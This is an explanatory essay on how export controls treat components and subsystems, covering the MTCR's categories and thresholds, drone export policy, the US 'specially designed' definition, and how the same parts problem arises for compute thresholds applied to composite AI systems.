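# How export controls treat components, subsystems and small amounts of controlled content, and what this means for AI

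## What export controls do with parts, and why AI raises the same question

Export controls are the laws by which a state decides which goods, software and know-how may leave its territory, where they may go and who may receive them. They cover arms and also dual-use items, which have ordinary civilian uses but can help someone make or use a weapon, such as a precise machine tool, a corrosion-proof pump or a fast chip. In a June 2026 paper, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguished these controls from trade sanctions. Sanctions are meant to change the behaviour of one state or person, while export controls traditionally apply to every recipient. Governments have lately blurred the distinction.

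### Licences, lists and the four regimes

Governments seldom forbid the export of a controlled item outright. Instead, they require a licence, which is official permission for a given export. An exporter applies by stating what the item is, who will get it and what they will do with it. To find out whether it needs a licence, the exporter consults a control list, which describes items by technical properties such as accuracy, range or computing speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency for dual-use exports, defends the great length of its list in *Part 730*. With exact parameters, a company can usually work out its product's status alone, whereas with broader criteria it would depend on officials' interpretations. The drawback is that a company can also design a product to fall just under an exact limit.

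Much of the content of national control lists comes from four groups of supplier states, all of which are informal and work by consensus. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) covers nuclear equipment, materials and technology; the Australia Group (1985) covers items useful for chemical and biological weapons; the Missile Technology Control Regime, or MTCR (1987), covers missiles and drones able to carry weapons of mass destruction; and the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) covers conventional arms and related dual-use items (Bromley and Maletta).

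None of these regimes issues licences or prosecutes anyone. According to the MTCR (2017) *Annex Handbook*, the 35 partners in the missile regime take no licensing decisions as a group. Each applies the common list, which has two categories of sensitivity, under its own law. The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group call themselves participants rather than members because no treaty binds them, and each makes its own decisions on export applications, according to the group's *About the NSG* page. The Wassenaar Arrangement also relies on national discretion. Participants in the chemical and biological regime "do not undertake any legally binding obligations", according to the Australia Group's *Introduction*, and the chair's statement from the Australia Group (2026) plenary repeats that its 42 countries and the European Union keep sovereign control over licensing and enforcement. Several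 agencies within one country may apply a regime's rules. In the United States, the Department of Energy, the Department of Commerce and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission all carry out the nuclear guidelines, according to the Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* leaflet.

So an agreed list entry binds no exporter until a government writes it into national law, and a single member can block agreement. Russia belongs to three of the four regimes and has vetoed new list entries. Bromley and colleagues report in *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter of SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, that a growing number of states and the EU have responded by adopting controls that Wassenaar members had discussed but could not agree on. As a result, a part that needs a licence in one country may not need one in another.

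### The American rules and their vocabulary

The United States has two main sets of export control rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the defence articles on the US Munitions List. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR, often loosely called the dual-use rules, also cover purely civilian goods and military items that do not warrant the stricter ITAR treatment.

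Every entry on the EAR's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). According to *Part 772*, the official definitions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the first character of an ECCN gives one of ten categories and the second gives one of five lettered groups. In 3A090, an entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment, assemblies and components. In 4E091, which BIS created in 2025 for the weights of certain AI models, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Items within BIS's jurisdiction that no entry describes are labelled EAR99.

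An item is "subject to the EAR" when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has authority over it. Newcomers often misread this term. BIS's *Part 734* states that being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean anyone needs a licence. An exporter first determines whether the item is subject to the EAR, and then whether a licence is needed.

The first question is whether BIS has jurisdiction over an item. It has jurisdiction over anything in the United States and anything of US origin, wherever it is. It also claims jurisdiction over some goods made abroad. These include goods with more than a permitted share of controlled US content, which is 10 or 25 per cent of value in most cases and zero in a few, and goods made directly with certain US technology, software or plant. Its jurisdiction excludes published information and software, apart from some encryption code. This exclusion is relevant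 to AI models that developers post for anyone to download.

The exporter then asks whether any rule requires a licence. The requirement usually comes from a list entry read together with the destination country. It can also come from the end use or end user, an embargo on the destination, or a general prohibition, such as the one on proceeding with a sale while knowing that a violation is about to occur. BIS notes that only a small percentage of exports subject to the EAR require a licence application. For example, a box of pencils sent from Ohio to Denmark is subject to the EAR but ordinarily needs no licence.

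Items also remain under US jurisdiction after they leave the country. If a distributor in Malaysia buys a controlled chip from Texas and ships it to a third country, the second shipment is a reexport and may need its own licence. A company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has also legally exported it to that person's country.

Lawyers use "end item", "component" and "part" in narrow senses. An end item is ready for its intended use, though it may still need ammunition, fuel or power. A component is useful only with an end item; BIS gives a car's engine, transmission and battery as examples. The US defence procurement rule *225.770-1 Definitions*, using wording from both the EAR and the ITAR, defines a part as a single unassembled element that normally can't be taken apart without ruining it. In ordinary speech and most of the policy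 debate, "part" also covers components.

### One machine in five crates

To see why parts are hard to regulate, suppose a control list covers milling machines that cut metal to within two micrometres. A manufacturer wants to sell one for $500,000 to a buyer whose government wants it for missile work, and the licensing office would refuse. The manufacturer takes the machine apart and ships the iron bed, spindle, motors, rotary table and electronic controller in five crates over five months. If the list covers only the finished machine and the law has no rule about parts, every crate clears customs because none contains a milling machine, and the buyer then assembles the parts.

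The government learns of this and adds the controller to the list because it is the hardest part to replace. The next buyer receives four crates, without the controller, then buys an ordinary industrial computer, which is not on any list, and hires two programmers. After some months of adjustment, the machine cuts to within two micrometres.

Meanwhile, a furniture-equipment firm has been fitting the same $20,000 controller into a $200,000 wood-cutting machine that no entry on the control list covers. Now that the controller is listed, the firm has to ask whether the whole machine needs a licence.

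These are separate problems, and a rule that solves one of them can leave the others untouched:

- A controlled part inside an uncontrolled whole. This is the wood-cutter. A listed object is physically present, and the dispute is over how far its status spreads. The law can let the control follow the part into any product, or let it lapse when the part makes up a small enough share, here a tenth of the price. An inspector can settle the matter from a bill of materials.
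- A controlled whole sent in pieces. Here the list names the whole, and one seller had it complete before taking it apart. The licensing office can list the pieces separately, or it can find a way to view the five shipments as one. For the latter it needs shipping records and a reason to compare them.
- A controlled capability built entirely from uncontrolled parts. After the buyer replaces the controller, nothing on the list has crossed a border. The listed thing comes into being only in the buyer's workshop, beyond the exporting state's reach. Sellers of the spindle and the computer may know nothing of each other. What remains for the law to act on is evidence about what the buyer intends, and that is the evidence an exporting state is least likely to have.

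### The same question for AI

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training, which together with its code let it run. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so lawmakers have used training compute as a rough sign of which models deserve attention. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes the two best-known examples. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP. Neither is an export control, but each applies its threshold to a single model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) observes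 that such thresholds take the trained model as the unit of regulation and ignore the computation users do with it afterwards.

Customers often use a composite (or "compound") AI system, whose abilities come from several models and tools working together. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes one on the market, in which a language model trained as an orchestrator divides each request among a pool of other models and returns the result as though a single model had answered. If a system combined three models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, each model would be at 60 per cent of the EU threshold. Their total, 1.8 × 10^25, would be well over it, but the threshold is defined for one model and includes no rule for adding them up. The European Commission can also designate a model by decision, without relying on the threshold, but again only one model at a time. SB 1047, a California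 bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, came a little closer to covering composite systems. As Pistillo and Villalobos note, it would have reached a copy of a covered model "combined with other software". That clause deals with a controlled part inside a larger whole, so it would not reach a system in which no individual model is covered.

This difficulty matters only if joining models adds capability. There is decent evidence that it does, but not that small models can be combined into a dangerous system, which would worry a regulator most. *SciOrch* (2026) reports that on a test of scientific reasoning, three models together answered 74 per cent of the questions correctly, almost double the best single score. That figure counts a question as correct if any of the three models got it right, whereas a working system would still have to pick out the right answer. The three were also frontier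 models of their day, not small ones. Ansari argues more directly that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model answering in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. Testing the models separately would not settle the question either. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) identified 23 types of failure from 150 incidents in working systems and concluded that the whole fails in ways its components do not. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats training thresholds as useful only if models below them stay harmless. For composite systems, combinations of those models must stay harmless too.

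Lowering the threshold until it catches the individual members of a system has the same drawback as listing every spindle and computer, because it also restricts ordinary uses. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several harmful campaigns with that of common academic and business workloads, and found that limits tight enough to stop the campaigns would disrupt many of the ordinary workloads. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, went further and argued that AI has no distinctive hardware or software elements that a state could restrict without hindering ordinary computing. Their point is stronger for software than for chips, since the US list already singles out some chips by performance. The legal idea of a component also fits AI less well than it fits a milling machine, because it depends on the part being useless until someone installs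 it, as a spindle is. A language model is a finished product that people use by itself every day, and it may show no sign that it will become part of a larger system.

### The decisions a rule-writer faces

Whoever drafts a control of this kind, for machine tools or for AI, has to settle roughly the following, and in roughly this order:

1. At what level to place the control: on the finished system, its major subsystems, its small parts, or the materials and tools that go into them.
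2. How to treat a part that no entry names but whose maker designed it for a controlled item.
3. When a controlled part brings the product around it under control, and whether a small enough share should free that product.
4. Whether to claim goods that contain no controlled part but that a foreign factory made with controlled technology.
5. What to do about a capability that someone assembles entirely from unlisted items.
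6. What would count as evidence that controls on parts have worked, given what Iraq, Libya and Russia managed to buy.
7. Where to set the numbers for AI chips, memory and servers, and whether to measure each unit or the group.
8. Whether model weights are an exportable item, and whether using a model or a chip from abroad over a network amounts to receiving it.
9. What the regulated unit should be when the system consists of several models, none of them regulated, and who in the chain of developers, integrators and users should have to apply for the licence.

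## Choosing the level of control: missiles, subsystems and parts

A state that wants to stop missiles spreading can control exports of the finished missile, the few large units that make it up, or the many valves, bearings and alloys inside those units. The founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) controlled all three, but they treated most of the parts much more leniently than the missiles and large units.

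Controlling only finished missiles would have achieved little. According to the MTCR handbook, manufacturers seldom ship a large rocket in one piece. They send the stages in separate crates for assembly near the launch pad. Some buyers also wanted only parts of a missile. Iraq, for example, tried to buy rocket stages from Italy in 1979, according to *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

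### Where the thresholds came from

Speier (1995), who worked on missile nonproliferation at the US Defense Department, gave a first-hand account of the negotiations in *The Missile Technology Control Regime*. According to a passage that CSIS reprints, a working group at the department met in June 1983 and defined the missiles it wanted to control by payload, range and accuracy.

- **Payload: 500 kg.** A staff member at a nuclear weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg.
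- **Range: 300 km.** The group looked at Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to appear, and judged this to be the shortest range that would interest military planners there.
- **Accuracy: 10 km.** Half the missiles fired would land within this distance of the target. With a 20-kiloton bomb aimed at a spread-out city, errors much larger than this would significantly reduce the damage.

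All three figures are proxies for the ability to deliver a crude nuclear weapon. This later caused trouble, because a machine can meet the payload and range thresholds without being much use for delivering one.

The group suggested banning exports of complete missiles, complete missile factories and possibly major missile subsystems. A buyer would then have to build missiles from "smaller bits and pieces", which the group expected to be difficult. It relied on that difficulty and did not assume that it could stop every part.

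### Two categories and one flat ban

Seven governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987. A short set of Guidelines sets out its licensing policy, and the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) lists what it controls. The Annex has 20 numbered items, three of them empty, in two categories.

| What the exporter wants to sell | Where the Annex lists it | Licensing policy |
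|---|---|---|
| Factories for Category I systems or subsystems | Items 1 and 2 (Category I) | No exports |
| Complete rockets and drones able to carry 500 kg to 300 km | Item 1 (Category I) | Strong presumption of denial |
| Complete subsystems for them | Item 2 (Category I) | Strong presumption of denial |
| Other rockets and drones with a range of 300 km, and some smaller stages and motors | Items 19 and 20 (Category II) | Case by case |
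| Components, materials, instruments and test equipment | Items 3 to 18 (Category II) | Case by case |

Item 1 applies regardless of purpose. It covers ballistic and cruise missiles, space launchers, research rockets, and target and reconnaissance drones. Item 2 covers rocket stages, motors and engines, guidance sets, the mechanisms that arm and fire a warhead, and re-entry vehicles, which protect a warhead as it returns through the atmosphere. It also covers thrust vector control, which steers a rocket by redirecting its exhaust.

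The "strong presumption to deny" applies to Category I exports regardless of their stated purpose, but a government may still approve an export on rare occasions. It must first obtain binding assurances from the recipient government about use and resale, and take responsibility itself for ensuring that the item is used only for its stated purpose.

There is no such exception for factories. In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, Vann Van Diepen, a former US official who ran the State Department's nonproliferation bureau, calls the rule against exporting production facilities the regime's only absolute prohibition. The ban exists because a country that buys a missile factory can become a new supplier, while one that buys missiles has only a fixed stock. A production facility is defined as equipment and software integrated into an installation. Item 2 lists individual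 pieces of production equipment separately, so a single jig designed for building rocket stages faces the presumption of denial but not the flat ban.

Category II is looser because most of its items have other uses. Governments consider applications case by case, but the strong presumption of denial still applies if they judge that the buyer intends to use an item to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Because each government decides for itself, if one partner refuses to sell a pump, another may be tempted to judge it harmless and take the order. The partners therefore agreed on a "no undercut" policy, which commits them to refuse an item if one of them has already refused it (CSIS).

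### Trading payload for range

A manufacturer decides which combination of range and payload to advertise, but the same rocket can trade some of one for more of the other. The MTCR Annex requires governments to take this trade-off into account when they review an application.

Take a rocket advertised as carrying 600 kg to 280 km, which on paper is 20 km short of Category I. Suppose it weighs 5,000 kg at launch, made up of 3,400 kg of propellant, 1,000 kg of structure and engine, and the 600 kg payload. Leaving aside air resistance and the pull of gravity during the burn, a rocket's final speed is proportional to the natural logarithm of its launch mass divided by its mass after the propellant has gone:

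- With 600 kg aboard, the ratio is 5,000/1,600 and its logarithm is 1.139.
- With 500 kg aboard, the ratio is 4,900/1,500 and its logarithm is 1.184.

The lighter rocket is about 3.9 per cent faster. Over short distances, range grows with the square of speed, so it flies about 7.9 per cent further and reaches 302 km. This makes it a Category I system, although the only change is that it carries 100 kg less payload.

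If the same rocket were advertised with a range of 280 km and a payload of 520 kg, this method would give a range of only about 284 km with 500 kg, and Item 1 would not cover the rocket. But it would reach 300 km with a payload of about 430 kg. Item 19 covers any complete rocket that can fly that far, whatever its payload, so the rocket would be in Category II.

The definition of range rules out some other ways of avoiding the controls. Range is the greatest distance the design allows with full tanks, on the best trajectory and in still air. For drones it is measured one way, and operating restrictions and the reach of data links do not count. A seller cannot bring a drone under the threshold by fitting a radio that works only to 250 km, or by allowing for a return flight.

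### Why subsystems have their own numbers

Only a complete vehicle has a range and payload, and the maker of a rocket motor may not know what vehicle the motor will power. To list motors, the drafters therefore needed a property that an exporter could measure on the motor itself.

Item 2 controls solid-fuel motors by total impulse, which is thrust multiplied by burning time. It covers motors of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds (Ns), such as one that pushes with 110,000 newtons for ten seconds. A rough calculation links this figure to the missile threshold of a 500 kg payload carried 300 km. The payload needs a speed of about 1,700 metres per second to coast that far, and reaching that speed takes about 850,000 Ns. The motor must also accelerate its own casing and overcome gravity and air resistance, so 1.1 million Ns is a plausible minimum for a missile with one motor. Motors from 841,000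 Ns up to 1.1 million Ns are in Item 20, where the looser Category II policy applies.

Liquid-fuel engines need slightly different wording. A solid motor contains all its propellant, so its total impulse is fixed when the factory casts the fuel. A liquid engine's total impulse depends on how much propellant its tanks supply, so Item 2 applies the 1.1 million figure to the whole propulsion system that the engine was designed or modified for.

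Measuring solid motors one at a time leaves a gap. Suppose a buyer wants two motors of 600,000 Ns each. Together they provide 1.2 million Ns, but each is below the thresholds in both Item 2 and Item 20. If the seller builds them into a stage usable in a Category I missile, the stage is a Category I item, because stages have no impulse threshold. If the buyer builds the stage, the exporting state has to rely on what it knows about the buyer's plans.

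For guidance sets, the threshold is an error of no more than 3.33 per cent of range. At a range of 300 km this is 10 km, the figure from 1983. Using a percentage lets the same entry apply to longer-range missiles, so at 1,000 km the threshold is about 33 km.

Numerical thresholds alone would still cover some subsystems built for other purposes. Governments may treat guidance sets designed for manned aircraft, or for missiles with a range under 300 km, as Category II. They may do the same for liquid engines of up to 1,000 newtons of thrust that keep satellites in position. In both cases the exporter must supply an end-use statement and keep to quantity limits.

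### When one subsystem decides the status of the whole

Listing subsystems separately raises the wood-cutter problem from the previous section, because a seller might put a Category I guidance set inside a product that is below every missile threshold. Under the introduction to the MTCR Annex, a system that includes a Category I item also counts as Category I, "except when the incorporated item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated".

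A licensing officer would apply the rule in three steps:

1. Compare each subsystem with the entries in Item 2, using the subsystem's own figures.
2. If one matches, treat the whole system as Category I, even if its range and payload are far below 300 km and 500 kg.
3. Ask whether the buyer could separate, remove or duplicate the matching subsystem. Only if all three are impossible does the system escape.

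Suppose a company sells a $1 million artillery rocket that carries 100 kg for 150 km. The rocket has a $50,000 guidance set that was designed for a 1,000 km missile and is accurate to 1 per cent of range. The set meets the Item 2 test and a technician can unbolt it, so the whole rocket becomes Category I. The rule has no minimum share, so it applies even though the set accounts for only 5 per cent of the price. If the company had designed a guidance set for this rocket instead, it could have asked for the Category II treatment available for short-range missiles.

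The Annex does not define the three verbs, but in their ordinary senses they cover different ways for a buyer to obtain the subsystem:

- **Separated** suggests dividing a product into its working units. A buyer might unbolt the listed lower stage of a research rocket and put a heavier upper stage on it.
- **Removed** suggests taking an item out of its host, as when a buyer pulls the guidance set from the artillery rocket and installs it in a larger missile.
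- **Duplicated** covers copying. The buyer's engineers can leave the subsystem where it is, measure it and learn to make more, so one purchase could start a production line.

The first two verbs overlap, and one might have covered both. Duplication is the hardest test to pass. A manufacturer can seal a device so that removing it destroys it, but can hardly prove that a capable state could never copy it. If officials applied this test literally, few items would qualify for the exception. The exception also has to require that all three be impossible, because otherwise a manufacturer could escape control by welding in a part that any good workshop could reproduce.

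Category II items do not pass on their status in this way. The Annex even allows exporters to send certain listed jet engines as part of a manned aircraft, and listed propellant valves and pumps as part of a satellite. The rule for metal fuel powders is stricter. If one grain size in a mixture is controlled, the whole mixture is controlled, presumably because a buyer could sieve out the controlled grains.

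### Space launchers

The Guidelines say they will not impede national space programmes, as long as those programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. That condition is very hard for a space launcher to meet. According to the MTCR handbook, a launcher can serve as a ballistic missile once its owner adds a weapon and different guidance algorithms, and many launchers were developed from missiles and share components with them. Even a launcher for satellites weighing less than 500 kg may be able to carry more than 500 kg further than 300 km, because reaching orbit takes much more speed than travelling that distance.

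The regime therefore treats launchers and missiles alike. The United States went further in 1993, when it adopted a policy of generally not supporting launcher programmes in countries outside the regime. These restrictions hurt governments with no interest in weapons. They also hurt buyers of missile defences, because an interceptor's booster can exceed the thresholds too. A restrictive reading of the rules once blocked foreign sales of Israel's Arrow 3 interceptor, which Germany is now buying (CSIS).

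President Biden relaxed the American policy in a memorandum of 3 January 2025. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) lists allied defence, the US defence industry and the AUKUS pact with Australia and Britain among the reasons. The guidance offers more flexible, case-by-case review for "certain partners with strong export control systems" (quoted in CSIS's *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*). It covers missiles and drones as well as launchers, and keeps the ban on exporting production facilities.

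Van Diepen objects that the memorandum separates space launchers from missiles. The United States can now help a non-member country's launcher programme while still refusing to support its large military missiles. This weakens the long-standing US argument against Iran and North Korea that a space launcher programme is really a missile programme. The objection has force because the hardware that launchers share with missiles has not changed. If Washington distinguishes launchers by who owns them, Russia can do the same for its own partners.

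### Drones

Item 1 applies the same 500 kg and 300 km thresholds to unmanned aircraft. This made sense for cruise missiles, but large reconnaissance drones later exceeded both. These drones fly slowly, return to base and often carry cameras. Manned aircraft are outside the regime, although a fighter-bomber can carry far more than 500 kg well beyond 300 km. But the Annex lists software for converting a manned aircraft into a drone that meets the Item 1 thresholds.

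From 2017 the United States tried to persuade its partners to loosen the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes a March 2018 proposal that would have moved drones below a certain speed into Category II, along with their parts and components. Including the parts mattered because, if the drones' subsystems had stayed in Category I, the inclusion rule could have returned the drones to that category.

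After three years of revised proposals, the Trump administration acted alone. In *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy*, Ortagus (2020) announced that the United States would use its "national discretion" to treat selected Category I drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II. Officials would review these exports case by case, without a presumption of denial. The Biden administration kept the policy.

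Speed is an imperfect way to tell a drone from a missile. The MTCR handbook puts most large drones at 360 to 640 km/h, well below the limit, but it gives about 610 km/h as the lower end of cruise-missile speeds. The 2018 proposal had dealt with this overlap by defining cruise missiles and excluding them. A speed limit alone would not have excluded the slowest cruise missiles.

In September 2025 the second Trump administration stopped comparing drones to missiles. The State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Gordon, 2025) gives the F-16 as an example. The change could clear the way for Saudi Arabia's request for more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers, according to Reuters reporting cited in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025).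 The Annex still lists drones beside missiles.

Christopher Ford, a State Department official when the 2020 policy came out, argued in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that many drones technically meet the Category I definition without posing the nuclear threat it was written to address. This seems right for slow reconnaissance aircraft, and the Congressional Research Service notes that RAND studies from 2014 and 2018 also played down the risk of proliferation through drones. Supporters also make a commercial argument. CSIS contends that American refusals to sell drones encouraged drone industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel and opened the market to China, whose exports come without American-style restrictions on use. It is hard to say how much of that growth the controls caused, since these countries had their own military reasons to build drones.

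Opponents worry that drones could be converted into cruise missiles or used to spray chemical or biological agents, but their better argument is about precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service, Van Diepen warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could help justify one for conventionally armed missiles. The debate has since moved in that direction. The January 2025 memorandum gave officials more flexibility on missiles, and CSIS now recommends a strong presumption of approval for missile exports to close allies. The Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, backed the 2025 change but pointed out that the government had not made clear which drones it would export, or to whom.

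American rules changed again in August 2026, this time for drones on the Commerce Department's list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) raised the endurance at which national-security controls begin from 30 minutes to three hours, but left the missile thresholds unchanged. According to *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, missile-technology controls still apply to any drone with a range of at least 300 km, whatever its payload. A licence exception allows some of these drones to be exported to close allies, but not those that can carry at least 500 kg that far.

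The same rule sorts drone parts by sensitivity. It relaxes controls on minor parts for military drones, including brackets, chargers and propellers. But a drone with less than three hours' endurance stays under the stricter controls if it carries certain listed thermal cameras, lasers or navigation units. The bureau was concerned that someone could buy a cheap drone and take the equipment out, the same risk covered by the word "removed" in the missile regime.

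China, which is not a member of the regime but agreed in 1992 to follow its Guidelines, also controls drones at more than one level. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reported in October that from 18 November 2026 exporters would need authorisation for certain long-endurance drones and for certain autopilots and dedicated engines.

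## Deciding which parts count as specially designed

China's new rule on "dedicated" drone engines works only if exporters can tell which engines are dedicated. Every control list has a version of this problem. A missile contains thousands of valves, brackets, connectors and circuit boards, and nobody could list them all or keep the list up to date. So drafters name the parts that worry them most and cover the rest with a phrase that ties a part to a listed item, such as "and specially designed components therefor". Which other parts are controlled then depends on what that phrase means.

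### From narrow to wide

The missile regime uses three such phrases for hardware, and the MTCR Annex explains each of them.

| Phrase | Parts it covers | The Annex's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| "Specially designed" | Parts with unique properties for a set purpose and no other function or use | A machine that can make only one type of component |
| "Designed or modified" | Parts whose maker fitted them for a particular application, even if they have other uses | A titanium-coated pump designed for a missile, which can also move other corrosive fluids |
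| "Usable in" or "capable of" | Parts that are suitable, whatever their maker had in mind | Any memory circuit built to military specification, because it could work in a guidance system |

The pump is not controlled under the first phrase, because a chemical plant could also use it, but it needs a licence under the second, because its maker designed it for a missile. If the maker had designed an identical pump for the chemical plant, only the third phrase would cover it. The third phrase can be applied without knowing a part's history, but it also covers many memory circuits that will never be used in a missile.

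The drafters chose among the phrases entry by entry. The regime's strictest policy, the flat ban on exporting missile factories, uses the narrowest phrase and covers only production facilities "specially designed" for missiles. For complete subsystems, such as rocket stages, the Annex uses the broader term "usable", but this adds few products because few things work as a missile stage unless they were designed as one.

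The Nuclear Suppliers Group uses the phrase "especially designed or prepared", which comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty does not define it. "Prepared" seems to extend the phrase to ordinary equipment adapted for nuclear use, which would make it close in meaning to "designed or modified". It would not cover an unaltered commercial valve that happens to suit an enrichment plant. The group lists valves of that kind separately, as dual-use items, and describes them by measurable properties that an exporter can check without knowing why the valve was designed. In the matching American entry, the Bureau of Industry and Security includes valves of at least 5 mm nominal size that have a bellows seal and a body or lining of aluminium, nickel or certain of their alloys.

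### Why the United States wrote its own definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft rule *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012) noted that the missile regime was the only one of the four to define the term. American dual-use rules used it widely but left it undefined outside missile entries. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2013), companies in the same industry read the term in very different ways. Some applied the missile regime's "no other use" reading to all their products. Others treated a part as specially designed if they had altered its shape even slightly for a controlled item. Two firms selling nearly the same bracket could therefore reach opposite answers, and the more cautious one would take on the burden of treating its bracket as controlled.

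The question became urgent during a wider reform, in which the Obama administration was moving less sensitive military items from the State Department's list to a new group of entries, the 600 series, on the Commerce Department's list. The State Department's rules had covered most military parts with broad wording such as "specifically designed or modified". Without similar wording in the new entries, the move would have accidentally removed controls from many parts. BIS considered naming the parts one by one, but expected this to take many years and require approval from the regimes that most of the list came from.

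BIS's first draft, in July 2011, tried to avoid relying on the designer's intent because the agency wanted a test that exporters, prosecutors and juries could apply without having to "divine the intentions of the original designer". Commenters pointed out that, without intent, the first sale could settle a part's status, and a general-purpose switch whose first buyer made tanks would become a tank part. The 2012 draft brought intent back, but only as a ground for release that the exporter has to prove.

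BIS also rejected the "no other use" reading. Two commenters had defended it by citing the minutes of a 1975 meeting of COCOM, the Western export control committee of the Cold War. In its Federal Register notice, BIS said the minutes were no longer instructive and that an exclusive-use test was inadequate for national security. BIS gave little detail, but an obvious weakness of the test is that a seller could keep almost any part from counting as specially designed by finding one other use for it.

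### Catch and release

The definition of "specially designed" is in section 772.1 of the EAR and took effect on 15 October 2013. It applies only where a list entry uses those words. It has two halves, which officials call the catch and the release. An exporter classifying a part works through three steps.

**If either US list describes the part itself**, by type or by technical properties, that entry determines the part's status, and the releases below do not remove the part from the entry.

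**Paragraph (a) can catch an item in two ways.** Paragraph (a)(1) catches any item that, as a result of its development, has properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance or function in the list entry. Paragraph (a)(2) catches any part, component, accessory, attachment or software "for use in or with" an item on either list.

**See whether paragraph (b) releases it.** One of these grounds is enough:

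1. An official ruling has already placed the part in an entry that does not use "specially designed", or in EAR99.
2. The part is a fastener, washer, spacer, insulator, grommet, bushing, spring, wire or solder.
3. It has the same function and performance, and the same or "equivalent" form and fit, as a part used in an uncontrolled item that is or was in production.
4. Its developer knew that it would go into both controlled and uncontrolled items.
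5. Its developer made it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
6. Its developer made it only for uncontrolled items.

"Uncontrolled" is a simplification here, because it covers both EAR99 items and items that the United States controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. This is the lightest level of US control, and it includes many civil aircraft. Grounds 3, 4 and 6 have extra conditions when the entry under review is itself at that level.

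BIS illustrates (a)(1) with a garage door opener. One entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosives electrically. An opener sends a coded radio signal, and someone could wire it to a charge, but it does not qualify because its short range and simple coding are only what a garage door needs. A transmitter with a longer range, protection against interference and signals specific to blasting caps would meet the test. For complete machines and materials, only (a)(1) applies, without the releases. The law firm Steptoe complains that it is often unclear which properties make such a product meet the criteria.

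Most of the parts that (a) catches fall under (a)(2), which applies however minor the part is. BIS considered using "peculiarly responsible" as the only test for parts and decided against it for two reasons. A simple part may still be essential for repairing a sophisticated weapon. BIS also wanted ten people with the same facts to agree on whether (a) caught a part, and it thought they would disagree about "peculiarly responsible".

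The State Department adopted nearly the same definition for the ITAR, with the same two halves, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Exporters must check the ITAR version first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) explains that one part may need separate reviews under the ITAR, the 600 series and the rest of the Commerce list. A part that isn't specially designed under the ITAR can still be specially designed under the 600 series.

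### A bolt and two valves

In this example, a missile is listed, an entry covers unnamed parts specially designed for it, and neither US list names any of the three parts below.

The first is a steel bolt that holds the missile's tail section together. (a)(2) catches it because it is for use in a listed item, but ground 2 releases it because it is a fastener. Ground 2 applies whatever the bolt's shape, material or purpose, so it would also release a titanium bolt designed only for this missile. Exporters therefore don't have to trace the history of each fastener.

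The second is a hydraulic valve rated at 200 bar that is used in a civil airliner now in production. The missile's maker orders the same model. Paragraph (a)(2) catches the valve because it is for use in the missile, and ground 3 releases it because of the airliner. Nobody has to find out which aircraft or weapon the designer had in mind. If the supplier moves the mounting lugs solely to fit the valve inside the missile's narrower body, ground 3 still releases it, because a form changed only to make the part fit counts as "equivalent".

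The third part is the same valve made in a stronger alloy so that it can work at 350 bar in the missile. Ground 3 now fails both because the valve's performance is different and because the new material changes its form for a reason other than fit. The Bureau of Industry and Security reaches the same result for an aircraft fuel pump that a manufacturer strengthens to pump at higher pressure. Ground 2 fails because a valve is not a fastener, and grounds 4, 5 and 6 fail because the supplier developed this version for the missile. The supplier can still ask for a ruling under ground 1, but the valve is specially designed unless the Commerce, State and Defense Departments all agree that it does not warrant control.

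If an airliner with the 350-bar valve later goes into production, ground 3 releases that valve too, including units used in missiles.

The assumption that no list names these parts is important. The MTCR Annex names flight control servo valves, which move a missile's steering surfaces. If the second valve matched a US entry of that kind, it would be controlled even though the airliner also uses it.

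### Proving what the designer intended

Grounds 4 to 6 depend on what the developer knew, which the exporter must show with documents from the time of development. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations and contracts as examples. Taken together, the documents must establish what the developer knew. An exporter without such documents cannot use these grounds, even if the engineers remember what they meant to build. Exporters who use these grounds must keep the documents under the EAR's record-keeping rules.

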